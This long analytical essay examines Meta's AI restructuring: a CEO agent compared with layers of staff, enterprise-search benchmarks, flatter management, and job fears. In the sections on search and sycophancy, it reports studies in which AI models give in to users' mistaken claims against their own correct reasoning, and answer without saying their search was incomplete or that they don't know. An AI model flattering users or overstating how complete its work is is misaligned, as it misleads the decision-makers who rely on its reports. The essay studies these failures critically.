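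More capable agents don't have to mean fewer jobs, and Zuckerberg has said he hopes Meta will use the gains to build more. But in Daily AI News' *Meta's AI push is reshaping how work gets done inside the company*, former Meta engineering director Erik Meijer argues that users couldn't absorb ten times as many new features, so the logical alternative would be to reduce headcount. This is probably the most important part of the employees' argument, because it applies even if Zuckerberg is sincere. However, it assumes that Meta would use the extra capacity to add features to its existing apps. The company could also create new products or, as Zuckerberg suggested in July, sell its internal tools to other businesses.

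Some critics object even if nobody loses a job. In *Training Your Replacement, One Keystroke at a Time*, De Stefano (2026) describes being required to train a possible replacement, a practice familiar from outsourcing and restructuring, as one of the most degrading experiences at work. He calls it "hidden wage theft", presumably because the employer gets both the work and the training data but pays only for the work. Training a successor is usually a separate task in outsourcing, whereas Meta's employees would be doing it whenever they used their computers.

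Employees' fear of being replaced could also make the agents worse. Second Brain can find only what people have put in documents, and My Claw depends on employees' chat logs and files. An engineer who thinks a well-documented job is easier to automate has a reason to explain things aloud, keep notes private or leave out awkward details. A chief executive's agent would then answer fluently from an incomplete record, and he could not easily tell what was missing.

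There is little evidence that Meta employees hid what they knew from colleagues. Gadget Review's *A Meta Engineer’s Revolt Against AI Surveillance Goes Viral* reports that some workers delayed installing the tracking software despite constant notifications, but they were refusing to let Meta record them. Other employees were enthusiastically building tools that made company knowledge easier to search, including Second Brain.

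Meta defended the tracking by saying it was building agents "to help people complete everyday tasks using computers", Allwork.Space reports. It addressed jobs later, after Reuters revealed the plans for Project OT. In a statement quoted in Outlook Business' *Meta wanted AI to replace humans*, the company called the project a "scenario planning exercise" that looked at redeployments, cuts and closing open roles. Meta said the exercise had led it to move thousands of employees to "priority work" on new teams, and that it had never assumed it would carry out every scenario.

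The Next Web reports that Meta moved 7,000 people into AI roles in the same week that it cut about 8,000 jobs, so nearly half of those affected stayed. This counts against the idea that Meta simply wanted to cut as many people as possible. But the work they moved to included producing training data for Meta's AI models, according to Outlook Business. Some employees who had worried about training agents through their ordinary work were now doing it as their main job. Kanchwala reports in *Most People Find The Work Soul-Crushing* that staff protested the reassignments and that Zuckerberg acknowledged their distress in an internal memo.

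Whether the employees were right depends on what happens to their old jobs and to the people who moved. In two or three years, Meta could report how many of the 7,000 still work there, what they do, and whether it hired anyone into the positions they left. So far, Zuckerberg has promised only no more company-wide layoffs in 2026. The Next Web points out that this leaves open cuts to individual teams and any layoffs in 2027.

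## Does a chief executive learn more from an agent or from layers of staff?

The Journal's source said Zuckerberg was using his agent to get answers he would otherwise have sought through layers of people. Ottino and Uzzi think he needs some of those people. Neither side has measured whether a chief executive learns more from an agent or from staff, but researchers have tested parts of the comparison elsewhere, including how well agents search company records and how managers decide after consulting AI.

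### How an agent answers from company documents

Meta has not published the CEO agent's design, so the agent may not use the usual retrieval method. In that method, a program splits the company's files into passages, often a few hundred words long, and indexes them before anyone asks a question. A keyword index lists the passages that contain each word. For a vector index, a language model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.

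If Zuckerberg asks why a launch has slipped, a keyword search favours passages that share the rarer words in his question. A vector search converts both the question and the passages into numbers and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, so it may find a message about a "delay" that never uses the word "slipped". Either way, the program passes only the best matches, perhaps 10 or 25, to the model that writes the answer.

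An agent's answer usually cites the original documents. A careful reader can use the citations to catch a misquotation, but not to find out what the search missed.

In the simplest systems the process ends there, but an agent can search again. The first search might turn up a plan in which the launch depends on a privacy review. The agent then looks for the review, finds a ticket, opens the chat thread linked to it, and discovers that the reviewers are waiting for a document that nobody has agreed to write. A single search would probably have missed that thread, because it doesn't mention the launch or a delay.

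Extra searches can make an agent much more accurate. *AgenticRAG* (2026) tested a small model, GPT-5-mini, on questions about 84 financial filings averaging about 140 pages each. The model answered 24% correctly after a conventional single search, 92% when it could keep searching, and 94% when it was given the right pages. Financial filings are much tidier than most company records, though, because companies write them carefully for outsiders.

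### A rough comparison

Suppose an engineer knows something that Zuckerberg ought to hear, and there are three layers of staff between them. If each layer passes on a relevant fact with probability 0.8, the fact reaches him with probability:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

Now suppose that employees write down 60% of such facts, and that the agent finds 90% of those:

0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

These numbers are invented, so the near tie between them means nothing. If employees wrote down only 40% of the facts, the agent's figure would fall to 0.36, and if they wrote down 80%, it would rise to 0.72. With these numbers, the agent does better than the staff when more than about 57% of the facts are in writing. Improving the search matters much less, because even an agent that found everything in the files would only reach 0.60.

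Removing one layer of staff would raise the figure for the hierarchy to 0.64, above the agent's. So Zuckerberg might learn more by flattening the hierarchy than by searching the company's documents, as long as the remaining managers still passed on as much as before.

He could also use both routes. If they failed independently, he would learn the fact from at least one of them about 78% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend not to write down what they are reluctant to tell their boss.

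The sum leaves out a lot of what staff do. A director may add that this team always misses its first date but always makes the second, which makes the news less alarming. A manager may notice that the engineer has misread a test result, while an agent may repeat the mistake and cite a source for it. The sum also omits any disagreement among staff about what a fact means, and their unprompted warnings about problems Zuckerberg has never thought to ask about.

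Speed is one advantage of the agent. A chief executive who gets an answer in two minutes can ask a follow-up question right away, and may learn more from ten quick questions than from one that staff take four days to answer.

### How much agents find

The assumption that an agent finds 90% of what is written down is optimistic for some questions. In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) created about 500,000 documents for a fictional AI company, mostly chat messages and emails. Some were misfiled and others contradicted each other, as happens in real companies. GPT-5.4 then answered 500 questions. It was right 69% of the time with keyword search, 51% with vector search, and 61% when it worked as an agent with tools for exploring the files, though its answers as an agent contained more of the relevant facts.

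On 20 questions that required every relevant document, none of the three methods got more than 40% right. For another 20 questions, the files did not contain the answer, and all three methods recognized this every time instead of inventing one. Most of the researchers work at Onyx, an AI software company, and the documents were synthetic, so the percentages may not apply to Meta. Meta's document collection is also presumably much larger, and Sun and colleagues found that both keyword and vector search got worse as they added documents.

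Later models can do very well once they have the right passages, and searching in more steps doesn't always help. *TILES* (2026) tested five models on 42 enterprise tasks, with and without the company's documents. Adding the 25 best-matching passages raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from about 66% to 90%. With a knowledge-base agent that searched in several steps, it scored only 91%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did considerably worse with the agent than with a single search.

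The most relevant test for a chief executive may be in *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work at Eon, which built a simulated financial technology company with 250 customers and more than 3,500 recorded calls. For some of the test questions, the most obvious record is wrong. For example, the sales system lists timing as the reason a customer dropped a purchase, but on a recorded call the customer blames an outage. In a real company, the salesperson might well know this, and might also have picked "timing" from the menu because it was less embarrassing.

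Claude Fable 5.1 answered 18 of 24 attempts correctly in its better set-up, including all 12 in which the clue was a remark on a call. GPT-6 Astra answered 13 correctly. These results are impressive because the agents had to find one remark among many calls and combine it with other records. They also suggest that an agent doesn't always have to rely on the version of events that staff have entered in a form.

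Nearly every agent failed two other questions. In one, the agent had to work out which of several renewal proposals a customer had signed. In the other, the company had two product roadmaps, one of which had quietly gone out of use. The agents gave one correct answer in 72 attempts. The best models also searched less on these questions than on any others, and they never said that they didn't know. Gruenbaum and colleagues point out that employees learn this kind of thing in their first weeks, but they did not test people on the same questions, so the comparison with staff is still a guess.

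An executive who asks whether anything could delay a launch needs a complete search, because one missing document may be the important one. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested how completely AI models search collections of up to 291,000 legal, medical, programming and fact-checking documents. Claude Opus 5.5 found 82% of the relevant documents, GPT-6 Astra 70% and GPT-6.1 Sol 63%. All three models judged individual documents well when given a small sample, so that was not the main difficulty. The two OpenAI models mostly relied on search rules instead of reading everything, and their answers rarely included a warning that the results might be incomplete, even when they had reviewed less than half of the collection. Opus 5.5 was more thorough, but it processed about two and a half times as much text as the collection contained.

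If we replace the 90% in the rough comparison with 82%, the agent's chance of delivering the fact falls to 0.49, just below the staff's. With 63%, it falls to 0.38, well below the staff's. Zhang and colleagues did not use company files, so these figures only show how sensitive the result is to that percentage.

Newer models seem to be better at this work. In the Eon test, GPT-6 Astra got 13 of 24 attempts right, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol got at most two. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* found in June 2025 that even the most advanced agents of the time struggled to search chat messages, meeting transcripts and code records, mainly because they failed to retrieve the right material. Later tests used different questions, so comparing their scores with that paper's can't show a trend. Agents still miss things without saying so.

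### What staff leave out

The figure of 0.8 for each layer of staff may be optimistic too. William Read (1962), in *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies*, compared the problems managers found hardest with what their superiors thought those problems were. The more a manager wanted promotion, the less accurate the superior's picture tended to be, especially when the manager didn't trust the superior. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser (1970) found in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* that people are less willing to pass on bad news than good news, even to strangers with no power over them.

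The chance that a layer of staff passes something on depends on what the news is. Suppose there are three layers, and each passes on 90% of good news but only 60% of bad news. Good news then reaches the chief executive 73% of the time and bad news only 22% of the time. He would get a consistently rosy picture even though nobody had told him anything false. An agent that finds 90% of what is written down would bring him slightly more of the bad news than the three layers do, even if employees wrote down only a quarter of it.

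The best argument for the CEO agent is probably that it can read an engineer's own notes, rather than a version passed up through three people who each have a reason to soften it. That would reduce the filtering at the top, which Uzzi and Ottino worry an agent will add to. The engineer may have already softened the notes, but then only one person has filtered them instead of four.

Read's finding about trust also suggests that hierarchies differ in how much bad news reaches the top. A chief executive whose staff trust him may hear most of it without an agent, while one who has recently laid off thousands of people, as Zuckerberg has, will probably hear less.

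### How managers decide after consulting AI

Getting a fact to the chief executive helps only if he then makes a better decision. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, describes the best-known experiment on this point, a study in Harvard Business Review of more than 300 managers and executives. Each saw a chart of Nvidia's recent share price, which had risen sharply, and privately forecast the price a month ahead. Some then consulted ChatGPT, while others discussed the question with peers. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more overconfident than the others, and their predictions were less accurate.

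This seems to support Ottino and Uzzi, since the peers may have supplied some of the doubt that ChatGPT didn't. But the experiment covered one stock over one month, and ChatGPT had no live market data. Bias in language models is also a more specific explanation. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026) summarizes work by the finance professor Clifton Green, who found that the models are too optimistic and expect rising stocks to keep rising. Changing the prompt reduced this bias only modestly. A rapidly rising stock is therefore close to the worst case for AI advice, and the result may have little bearing on questions whose answers are in a company's files.

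*Beyond Black Boxes* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that came closer to an executive's real work. The trial randomly assigned 976 managers to work on strategy with a purpose-built system of several AI agents, with general-purpose AI or without AI. Highly educated managers became more overconfident, biased and complacent about the AI, especially when they used agents that reasoned as they did. More experienced managers did not become overconfident, and their strategies improved significantly.

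Zuckerberg has run his company for more than 20 years, which is a reason to expect him to do well with an agent. Experience presumably helps because a manager who has often seen plans fail can recognize a weak one. It would help him less with questions about parts of Meta that he knows only through the agent.

Neither experiment included a hierarchy. The managers in the Nvidia study talked to peers, who had no reason to fear them, while a chief executive gets most of his information from people whose careers he controls. A fairer test would compare an agent with subordinates.

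### Answers that agree with the user

Language models often give the answers users seem to want, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A chief executive whose staff already agree with him too much might not notice when an AI agent does the same.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports the largest experiment on how sycophancy affects decisions. In it, 1,510 Americans did a series of tasks drawn from a set of 30, such as investing money or forecasting a company's earnings. Participants said which way they were leaning, and for most tasks they then talked to a chatbot for a few minutes before deciding. The chatbot used GPT-5.2 or the older GPT-4o and was clearly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it.

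The chatbot brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who decided without it. If sycophancy pushed people towards extremes, those choices should have moved further apart. People also became slightly more accurate on tasks with a right answer. When the researchers told the chatbot to be even more agreeable, the narrowing effect weakened, but choices still didn't move further apart than without AI. Of 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite result.

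The likely explanation is that people learned useful facts from the chatbot and discounted its flattery. A chief executive could do the same, particularly if he uses AI every day, since the frequent users in the experiment moved further from their initial leanings. But the participants were deciding about small sums in unfamiliar tasks, and few had a reputation to defend, whereas Zuckerberg often asks about strategies he has announced himself.

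People may be more vulnerable to sycophancy when they are personally involved. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) had participants discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic one were less willing to repair the relationship. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the study compares two kinds of AI, so it doesn't show whether people would have behaved better without AI.

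Other tests look at the models instead of their users. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had an AI play a confidently mistaken person who kept arguing for up to 25 turns. On questions with a false assumption built in, all four commercial models usually ended up endorsing the error:

| Model | Endorsed the error within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
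| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

In a few of these failures, the model never had the right answer, but in many others it had the right answer and gave in anyway. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it often still contained the correct position when the model gave in.

Few executives would argue with software for 25 turns, but it is easy to imagine one arguing for five. A vice-president might give in even sooner. Tang and colleagues did not test people, so their results can't show that an agent is more compliant than an ambitious subordinate.

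A single instruction can make an agent much less compliant, which is not true of a subordinate. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models in conversations where a simulated user pressed for a preferred answer. The models failed in 26% to 64% of these conversations. When the researchers told them to put accuracy first, every model improved. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27% to 3%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 64% to 7%. The models also became colder towards upset users, but that matters much less in a tool for checking launch dates than in a companion.

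Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found that sycophancy was not rising over time, but they don't report that it was falling. An executive who wants frank answers should ask for them in the agent's standing instructions rather than wait for the problem to disappear.

Even that may not be enough, because a leading question can also affect the search. If Zuckerberg asks why a new app is doing so well, the best-matching passages will tend to say that it is. The model may then summarize them accurately and still give a one-sided answer. An agent can guard against this by also searching for the opposite claim before it writes the answer.

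### Writing for the chief executive's agent

In all of these tests, the people who wrote the files did not know that an agent would read them for the boss. Meta employees may know or suspect that Zuckerberg's agent reads their files, at least the ones they think it can see, and this could change the share of facts they write down.

The effect could go either way. One precedent is the 1993 decision by the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, to publish transcripts of its meetings after a delay of several years. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, compared the discussions before and after the change. They found evidence that members prepared more carefully but also conformed more, and concluded that the benefit from better preparation probably outweighed the harm from conformity.

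If something similar happened at Meta, Zuckerberg would get better records of dates, costs and test results, but those records would include fewer doubts. His agent would become more reliable on routine facts but less so on the most important warnings.

Some employees might also start writing for the agent the way website owners write for search engines. Without lying, a team that wants attention could describe its successes in short, clear documents full of words Zuckerberg is likely to use. A human director might quickly notice the tactic, but an agent might rank those documents first.

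AI now also writes some of the documents. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* describes an argument by Matthias Holweg and Thomas Davenport that careless use of AI degrades the knowledge a company relies on. The article adds that no controlled study has tested this idea, but it is easy to imagine how it could happen in a company with tools like My Claw. If one agent summarizes an engineer's work for a manager's agent, which summarizes it for a director's, the CEO agent will again be reading information that has passed through several layers. Each agent can leave out a fact, just as a person can, but no agent will mention it to Zuckerberg in person.

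### How Meta could find out

To compare the agent with layers of staff, Meta could list, say, 50 unpleasant surprises from recent years, such as missed launches and failed products, and ask the people involved who knew about each one and when. It could then give the agent only the files that existed a month before Zuckerberg found out and ask it the sort of general question he might have asked at the time. This would show how often somebody had written the warning down and how often the agent could find it, which are the two numbers in the agent's half of the rough comparison. The interviews would show where the warning had stopped on its way up through the staff, although people tend to remember who warned whom in ways that flatter themselves.

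The list should also include projects that went well. An agent that predicts disaster every time would find every warning and be useless.

To compare the agent with Zuckerberg's staff directly, Meta would need a trial with new questions. For six months, it could randomly assign each of his questions to the agent, his staff or both. Reviewers who didn't know the source of each answer could later determine which facts had mattered, whether he had received them correctly and in time, and whether anyone had raised an objection that changed his decision.

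Such a trial could only detect a large difference. If staff deliver about half of the important facts, Meta would need roughly 90 facts in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 20-percentage-point improvement. It would need more than 4,000 in each group to detect a three-point improvement, like the gap in the rough comparison, but a difference that small would hardly justify reorganizing how a chief executive gets his information.

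Meta should also repeat the trial after a year. By then employees would have had time to change what they write, and managers to stop passing on news they assumed the agent had already delivered.

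## Can a company work with far fewer managers?

Meta began removing managers without waiting for such a trial. During Zuckerberg's "year of efficiency" in 2023, the company asked many managers and directors to become individual contributors or leave (Tronco, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks*). In 2025 and 2026 it went further, trying small pods under a shared unit head and a large engineering organization with up to 50 people per manager.

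### The pods

The pods began as a pilot in 2025 under Ime Archibong, a vice-president of product management. Arise TV's *Meta’s AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave*, which draws on a Reuters investigation, describes five pods, each with two or three engineers and a designer. Each pod was supposed to build prototypes in four-week sprints, so it could try about six ideas in the six months a conventional team took to complete one planning cycle. Archibong compared this to a fast break in basketball, which lets a team take more shots.

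Some of the inspiration came from Asia, which Alex Schultz, Meta's chief data officer, and Naomi Gleit, its head of product, visited in 2025. They admired how start-ups there had organized around AI. Gleit told Reuters that practices in Meta's Singapore office had inspired some of the teams in California and New York, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*.

By October 2025 Meta had an internal "AI-Native Playbook" that encouraged other teams to adopt the model. TechSpot reports that the playbook proposed the single "builder" title, fewer layers of management, and pods that report to senior unit leaders. Under a related "village approach", each senior leader would oversee 30 to 50 people, while pod leads would run the daily work without formal management authority.

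Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and smart glasses, tried the idea on a larger scale. About 1,000 people in its developer tools department were to become AI Builders, AI Pod Leads or AI Org Leads, according to The Decoder's *Meta tests new way of working with "AI-native pods" to boost productivity*, which cites Business Insider. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters investigation, reports that Zuckerberg and his senior executives made small teams central to Project OT in January 2026.

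Reuters found that at least 11 Meta units, including engineering and research teams, had adopted pods by June. The number of employees involved is unclear, since a unit might have 40 people or 1,000. Meta told Reuters only that teams had tested different ways of becoming more agile.

### The applied AI unit

Maher Saba's applied AI organization began in March 2026 with the job of building tools and tests to speed up the development of AI agents. Saba's end goal was for agents to do most of the work of building, testing and shipping Meta's products while people monitored them, according to The Star's *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team* (2026). In June, *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) put the organization's size at 6,500 people, many of whom had not chosen to join. Tronco puts it at roughly 7,000.

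The Wall Street Journal reported the ratio of 50 employees to one manager. If every manager in a unit of 7,000 people had 10 direct reports, the unit would need 700 managers at the lowest level, 70 above them, and seven more who reported to Saba. With 50 direct reports each, it would need 140 managers at the lowest level and three above them. The wider span would cut the cost of management, since the unit would need over 600 fewer managers. But it would do little to shorten the chain of people a message passes through, because it would remove only one layer between an engineer and Saba.

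### How many people one manager can help

*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), by the economist Luis Garicano, models when one manager can oversee many workers. In the model, a hierarchy saves everyone from having to learn everything. Workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest to managers, who specialize in harder ones. A manager's time limits how many workers they can help.

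Suppose each worker meets one problem per unit of time and passes up a share *p* of them, and each of those takes *h* units of the manager's time. A group of *n* workers then uses *n* × *h* × *p* units of the manager's time for every unit that passes. The manager has only one to give, so the largest possible group is:

*n* = 1 / (*h* × *p*)

If the unit is a working day, an engineer who runs into one problem a day and takes every fifth one to the manager has a *p* of 0.2. If the manager spends half a day on each one, *h* is 0.5 and the manager can serve 10 engineers.

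To serve 50 engineers, the manager would need each of them to ask for help only once every 25 working days (*p* = 0.04), or would have to deal with each problem in about 48 minutes (*h* = 0.1). Smaller improvements in both would also be enough, such as each engineer asking every 10 working days and each question taking the manager a fifth of a day.

AI tools could plausibly lower both. An engineer who finds an answer with Second Brain doesn't have to ask a manager, which lowers *p*. An agent could also lower *h* by collecting the relevant documents before the manager looks at the problem. Moving from 10 people to 50 takes a fivefold improvement overall. That is a lot to expect from document search, but less far-fetched if agents also do much of the engineering.

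Meta has not published figures for either quantity, and a fall in *p* would not always be an improvement. An engineer who gets a confident but wrong answer from an agent may not realize that the problem needed a manager. The manager would seem able to handle 50 people until the mistakes showed up.

### Which decisions would move

Garicano later worked with Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen on how technology affects who makes decisions in a company. Their paper, *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014), argues that easier access to knowledge lets people solve more problems themselves, so decisions move down the hierarchy. Easier communication lets people rely more on a manager's directions than on their own knowledge, so decisions move up.

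This pattern appeared in data on manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. Production workers with software for computer-assisted design and manufacturing tended to have more autonomy, as did plant managers with software that gave them better information about their operations. These technologies were also associated with wider spans of control. Both groups tended to have less autonomy in firms with internal data networks, which make communication easier.

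Second Brain seems to be a tool for getting knowledge. If engineers can use it to find out for themselves what the company has already tried, they can make more decisions without a manager. This is an inference, because nobody appears to have tested the idea on Meta's tools.

The CEO agent would probably have the opposite effect, because it makes it easier for Zuckerberg to find out what is happening several levels below him. Once he knows within minutes why a launch is late, he may be tempted to decide what to do about it instead of leaving the decision to a director. Meta could then have fewer managers without giving its engineers more freedom, which would fall short of "elevating individual contributors". Zuckerberg could also use the agent only to stay informed, so the effect depends on his habits as well as on the technology.

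My Claw is harder to place because it makes it cheaper both to look things up and to pass a question to someone else.

Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs (2025) added AI agents to a model of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. In their model, AI that works by itself but can solve only fairly basic problems pushes people into handling the exceptions and makes firms smaller and less decentralized. More advanced AI has the reverse effect. These results are theoretical, but they suggest that the effect on management depends on how good the agents are.

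Saba's plan for people to monitor agents resembles the basic case, because people would mostly handle what the agents couldn't. An engineer who monitors agents is already a kind of manager. The formula applies to the engineer too, since agents that often need help will take up the engineer's day just as inexperienced staff would take up a manager's. A ratio of 50 people to one manager leaves out this supervision.

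### Appraisals, hiring and disputes

In Garicano's model, managers only solve problems that workers pass up to them. Real managers also appraise people, hire them and settle their disputes. Much of this takes about the same time per person however good the team's software is. If it takes an hour of a 40-hour week, each employee uses another 0.025 of the manager's time:

*n* = 1 / (*h* × *p* + 0.025)

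The hour is an invented figure, but it changes the result a great deal:

| How often each engineer needs half a day of help | Span if the manager only solves problems | Span with an extra hour a week per person |
|---|---|---|
| Every 5 working days | 10 | 8 |
| Every 10 working days | 20 | 13 |
| Every 25 working days | 50 | 22 |
| Never | No limit | 40 |

The extra hour hardly matters to a manager with 10 reports, but it rules out having 50, even if the engineers never ask for help. As AI tools answer more of the engineers' questions, the rest of the manager's job becomes the main limit on how many people one manager can supervise.

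David Garvin (2013) writes in *How Google Sold Its Engineers on Management* that Google's founders removed engineering managers in 2002, long before the company had AI agents, to encourage the free exchange of ideas. They gave up after a few months because too many people were going directly to Larry Page, one of the founders, about expense reports and personal conflicts. Garvin also notes that engineering managers at Google commonly had as many as 30 direct reports, so a large technology company could work with many people under each manager, though not without managers.

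Meta has tried to make appraisal quicker. The Star reports that some Reality Labs teams had fewer managers, who used AI-generated performance reports to keep track of large teams. Meta told Reuters that people, not AI, decided performance ratings and promotions. Both can be true, since a manager can read an AI-generated report and then choose the rating. But someone who directly manages 50 people has less than an hour a week for each, even with no other work, and may know little about some of them beyond what is in the report.

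### Pod leads without authority

Pods are another way to deal with a manager's limited time. A unit head with 50 people in pods of five can work mainly through 10 pod leads, a normal number for one manager. The pod leads answer most questions and send the unit head only those they can't solve. In Garicano's model, the leads need only more knowledge than the people they help, not formal authority.

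Pod managers do need authority for other parts of the job. One employee assigned to manage a pod complained internally about having no manager training, adding, "I'm not getting access to ratings & manager tools." TechSpot, summarizing Reuters, says the plan confused some workers. These accounts are thin evidence of how pods worked across 11 units, because they include only one specific complaint and new structures often cause confusion at first.

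Training would solve part of the problem, but the pod lead would still watch people work every day without being able to rate them. The unit head would have to rate up to 50 people while seeing much less of their work. If two builders disagreed over who should do an unpopular task, the pod lead could try to persuade them but might have to ask the unit head to decide.

Meta could give pod leads control over ratings, but they would then effectively be managers. With pods of five, a unit of 50 would have 10 pod leads in addition to the unit head. A conventional structure with 10 people per manager would need only five managers. Pods therefore reduce the time spent on management only if their leads spend little time managing, and they have other drawbacks, such as having few people to cover on-call shifts, which Gergely describes.

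### What happened in other flat organizations

Meta's ratio of 50 engineers per manager surprised even people who study flat organizations. The usual outer limit is considered to be 25 people per manager, according to *Meta's new AI team has 50 engineers per boss* (Zillman, 2026). André Spicer, a professor of organizational behavior and executive dean of Bayes Business School in London, told Zillman that Meta's plan was "going to end in tragedy." He puts the best number per manager at seven, give or take a few.

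Spicer thinks flat structures can suit software engineering, because engineers coordinate with their peers and share professional norms. Even there, he expects managers to burn out and less experienced employees to get overlooked. Many people in the middle would lack direction, and the loudest employees and the problem cases would take up most of the manager's attention. Large teams then tend to split into smaller groups with makeshift hierarchies. Meta's use of pod leads looks like an official version of these hierarchies.

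Many other American companies are also giving each manager more people to supervise. Zillman cites a Gallup report in which the average number of people reporting to a manager rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025, nearly 50% more than in 2013. The latest increase came largely from a rise of two percentage points in the share of teams with 25 or more people, so a typical manager's team may have grown much less than the average suggests. The figures also don't show whether the larger teams work well or whether AI contributed to their growth.

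The best-known failed attempt was at Zappos, an online shoe retailer owned by Amazon. In 2015 it introduced "holacracy", a system without job titles or managers, and its chief executive offered to pay employees to leave if they weren't fully committed. Zappos later brought managers back to help its staff focus on customers. This is only a modest warning for Meta, because Meta kept some managers and has far better software than Zappos had in 2015.

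Office computers may be a better precedent. Spicer says they led companies to cut many middle managers in the 1980s and 1990s, but that the number grew again as companies became more complex and tried to serve more groups of people. Garicano's model offers a possible reason. A new tool helps workers solve familiar problems, but a company that uses it to enter new markets will meet unfamiliar ones, and its workers will need help more often. Zuckerberg wants Meta to use its gains from AI to build more products, so the same could happen there.

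Spicer accepts that AI might ease some of the difficulties by allocating tasks and counselling employees, which middle managers usually do. Allocating tasks seems easier to automate, because an agent can identify who has the relevant skills and time, whereas an employee with a grievance may want to talk to someone who can do something about it.

An organization scholar writing in Fortune (2023) about Meta's earlier cuts also doubted that removing managers would reliably make a company more efficient. None of these examples is similar enough to Meta to settle the question, but they suggest that companies can work with fewer managers for some time before the problems become obvious.

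### Meta's partial retreat

At first, Meta kept removing managers. Tronco reports that managers made up a disproportionate share of the people Meta laid off in May. The company also moved some of the remaining managers into individual contributor roles, according to IBTimes UK's *Managers Who Survived Meta's Massive AI Layoff Forced to Switch*.

The applied AI unit then became a focus of employees' anger. Stan reports that even Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, called the reorganization "atrocious". Tech Brew's *Meta’s move-fast-and-break-morale era* reports that Meta proposed a cap of about 20 direct reports per manager, down from 50, to improve morale. Meta also proposed improving office kitchens and letting the unit's engineers apply for other jobs at the company.

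In September, Business Insider reported that Meta had begun asking individual contributors in the unit whether they wanted to become managers again. Some of the people Meta had transferred to the unit were former managers. Tronco says the story came from four people familiar with the matter and that returning to management was reportedly voluntary. Meta did not immediately respond to Tronco's request for comment.

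The cap could explain why Meta wanted more managers. With 20 people per manager instead of 50, a unit of 7,000 would need 350 managers at the lowest level, 210 more than before. None of the published accounts connects the request with the cap, though. It also isn't clear how many people accepted or whether every team now keeps to the limit.

This is the strongest evidence against a ratio of 50 to one, because Meta had good reasons to want it to work and began to reverse it within about six months. But many people in the unit had not asked to join and disliked the work, so a manager may have had more complaints to deal with than usual. A group of volunteers might have coped better with the same ratio.

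The result is also hard to interpret because of the kind of work involved. Much of it was writing coding problems, which some employees found repetitive. People doing repetitive work should soon need little help, so one manager should be able to oversee more of them. If managers were still overstretched, the most likely cause was other parts of their job, such as dealing with unhappy staff and requests to move, rather than technical questions. This is a guess, because no one has published how the unit's managers spent their time.

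Meta has backed away from its most extreme ratio, but even the new cap of 20 people per manager would leave it unusually flat. The American average is 12.1, and Zillman describes 25 as the outer limit.

Reuters couldn't determine in August what Meta planned to do next with its workforce, and Meta does not appear to have announced since then whether the 11 units have kept their pods. On 15 October, Meta's engineering blog published *How Meta Built Forum With AI-Native Engineering* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which describes engineers adopting "a whole new way of working" to build the app. Meta is evidently still promoting AI-native engineering, but engineers can work that way under any number of managers.

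The 11 units could still be a useful test if Meta compared them with similar units that kept conventional teams. It could measure how long people waited for a decision, how often they appealed their ratings, and how many good engineers left. It would also have to count the hours pod leads spent managing, because a company can appear to have removed its managers when people still do the same work under another title.

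## Have AI agents raised what Meta delivers?

Small teams and flat units make sense only if people with AI tools get more done. Zuckerberg told investors in January 2026 that this was starting to happen, and by then Meta was pressing all its employees to use the tools. The most informative figures, from June, show that Meta's engineers were changing far more code than a year earlier, but users were getting only moderately more from it.

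### How Meta pushed employees to use AI

In November 2025 Janelle Gale, Meta's head of people, told staff in a memo that their performance reviews would consider their "AI-driven impact" from 2026. HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025) quotes her as wanting to "recognize people who are helping us get there [to an AI-native future] faster". The policy was fully in force by February, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026).

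Meta changed the rest of its review system at about the same time. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company would reward output over effort, and would hold reviews and pay bonuses twice a year. Employees would so find out within months whether their use of AI had been rewarded. Meta also offered them plenty of help, including the frequent hackathons and AI tutorials that Bobrowsky described in March.

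Rewarding impact is sensible, but impact is hard to judge, especially for a manager with 50 direct reports. It is much easier to see how often someone uses the tools.

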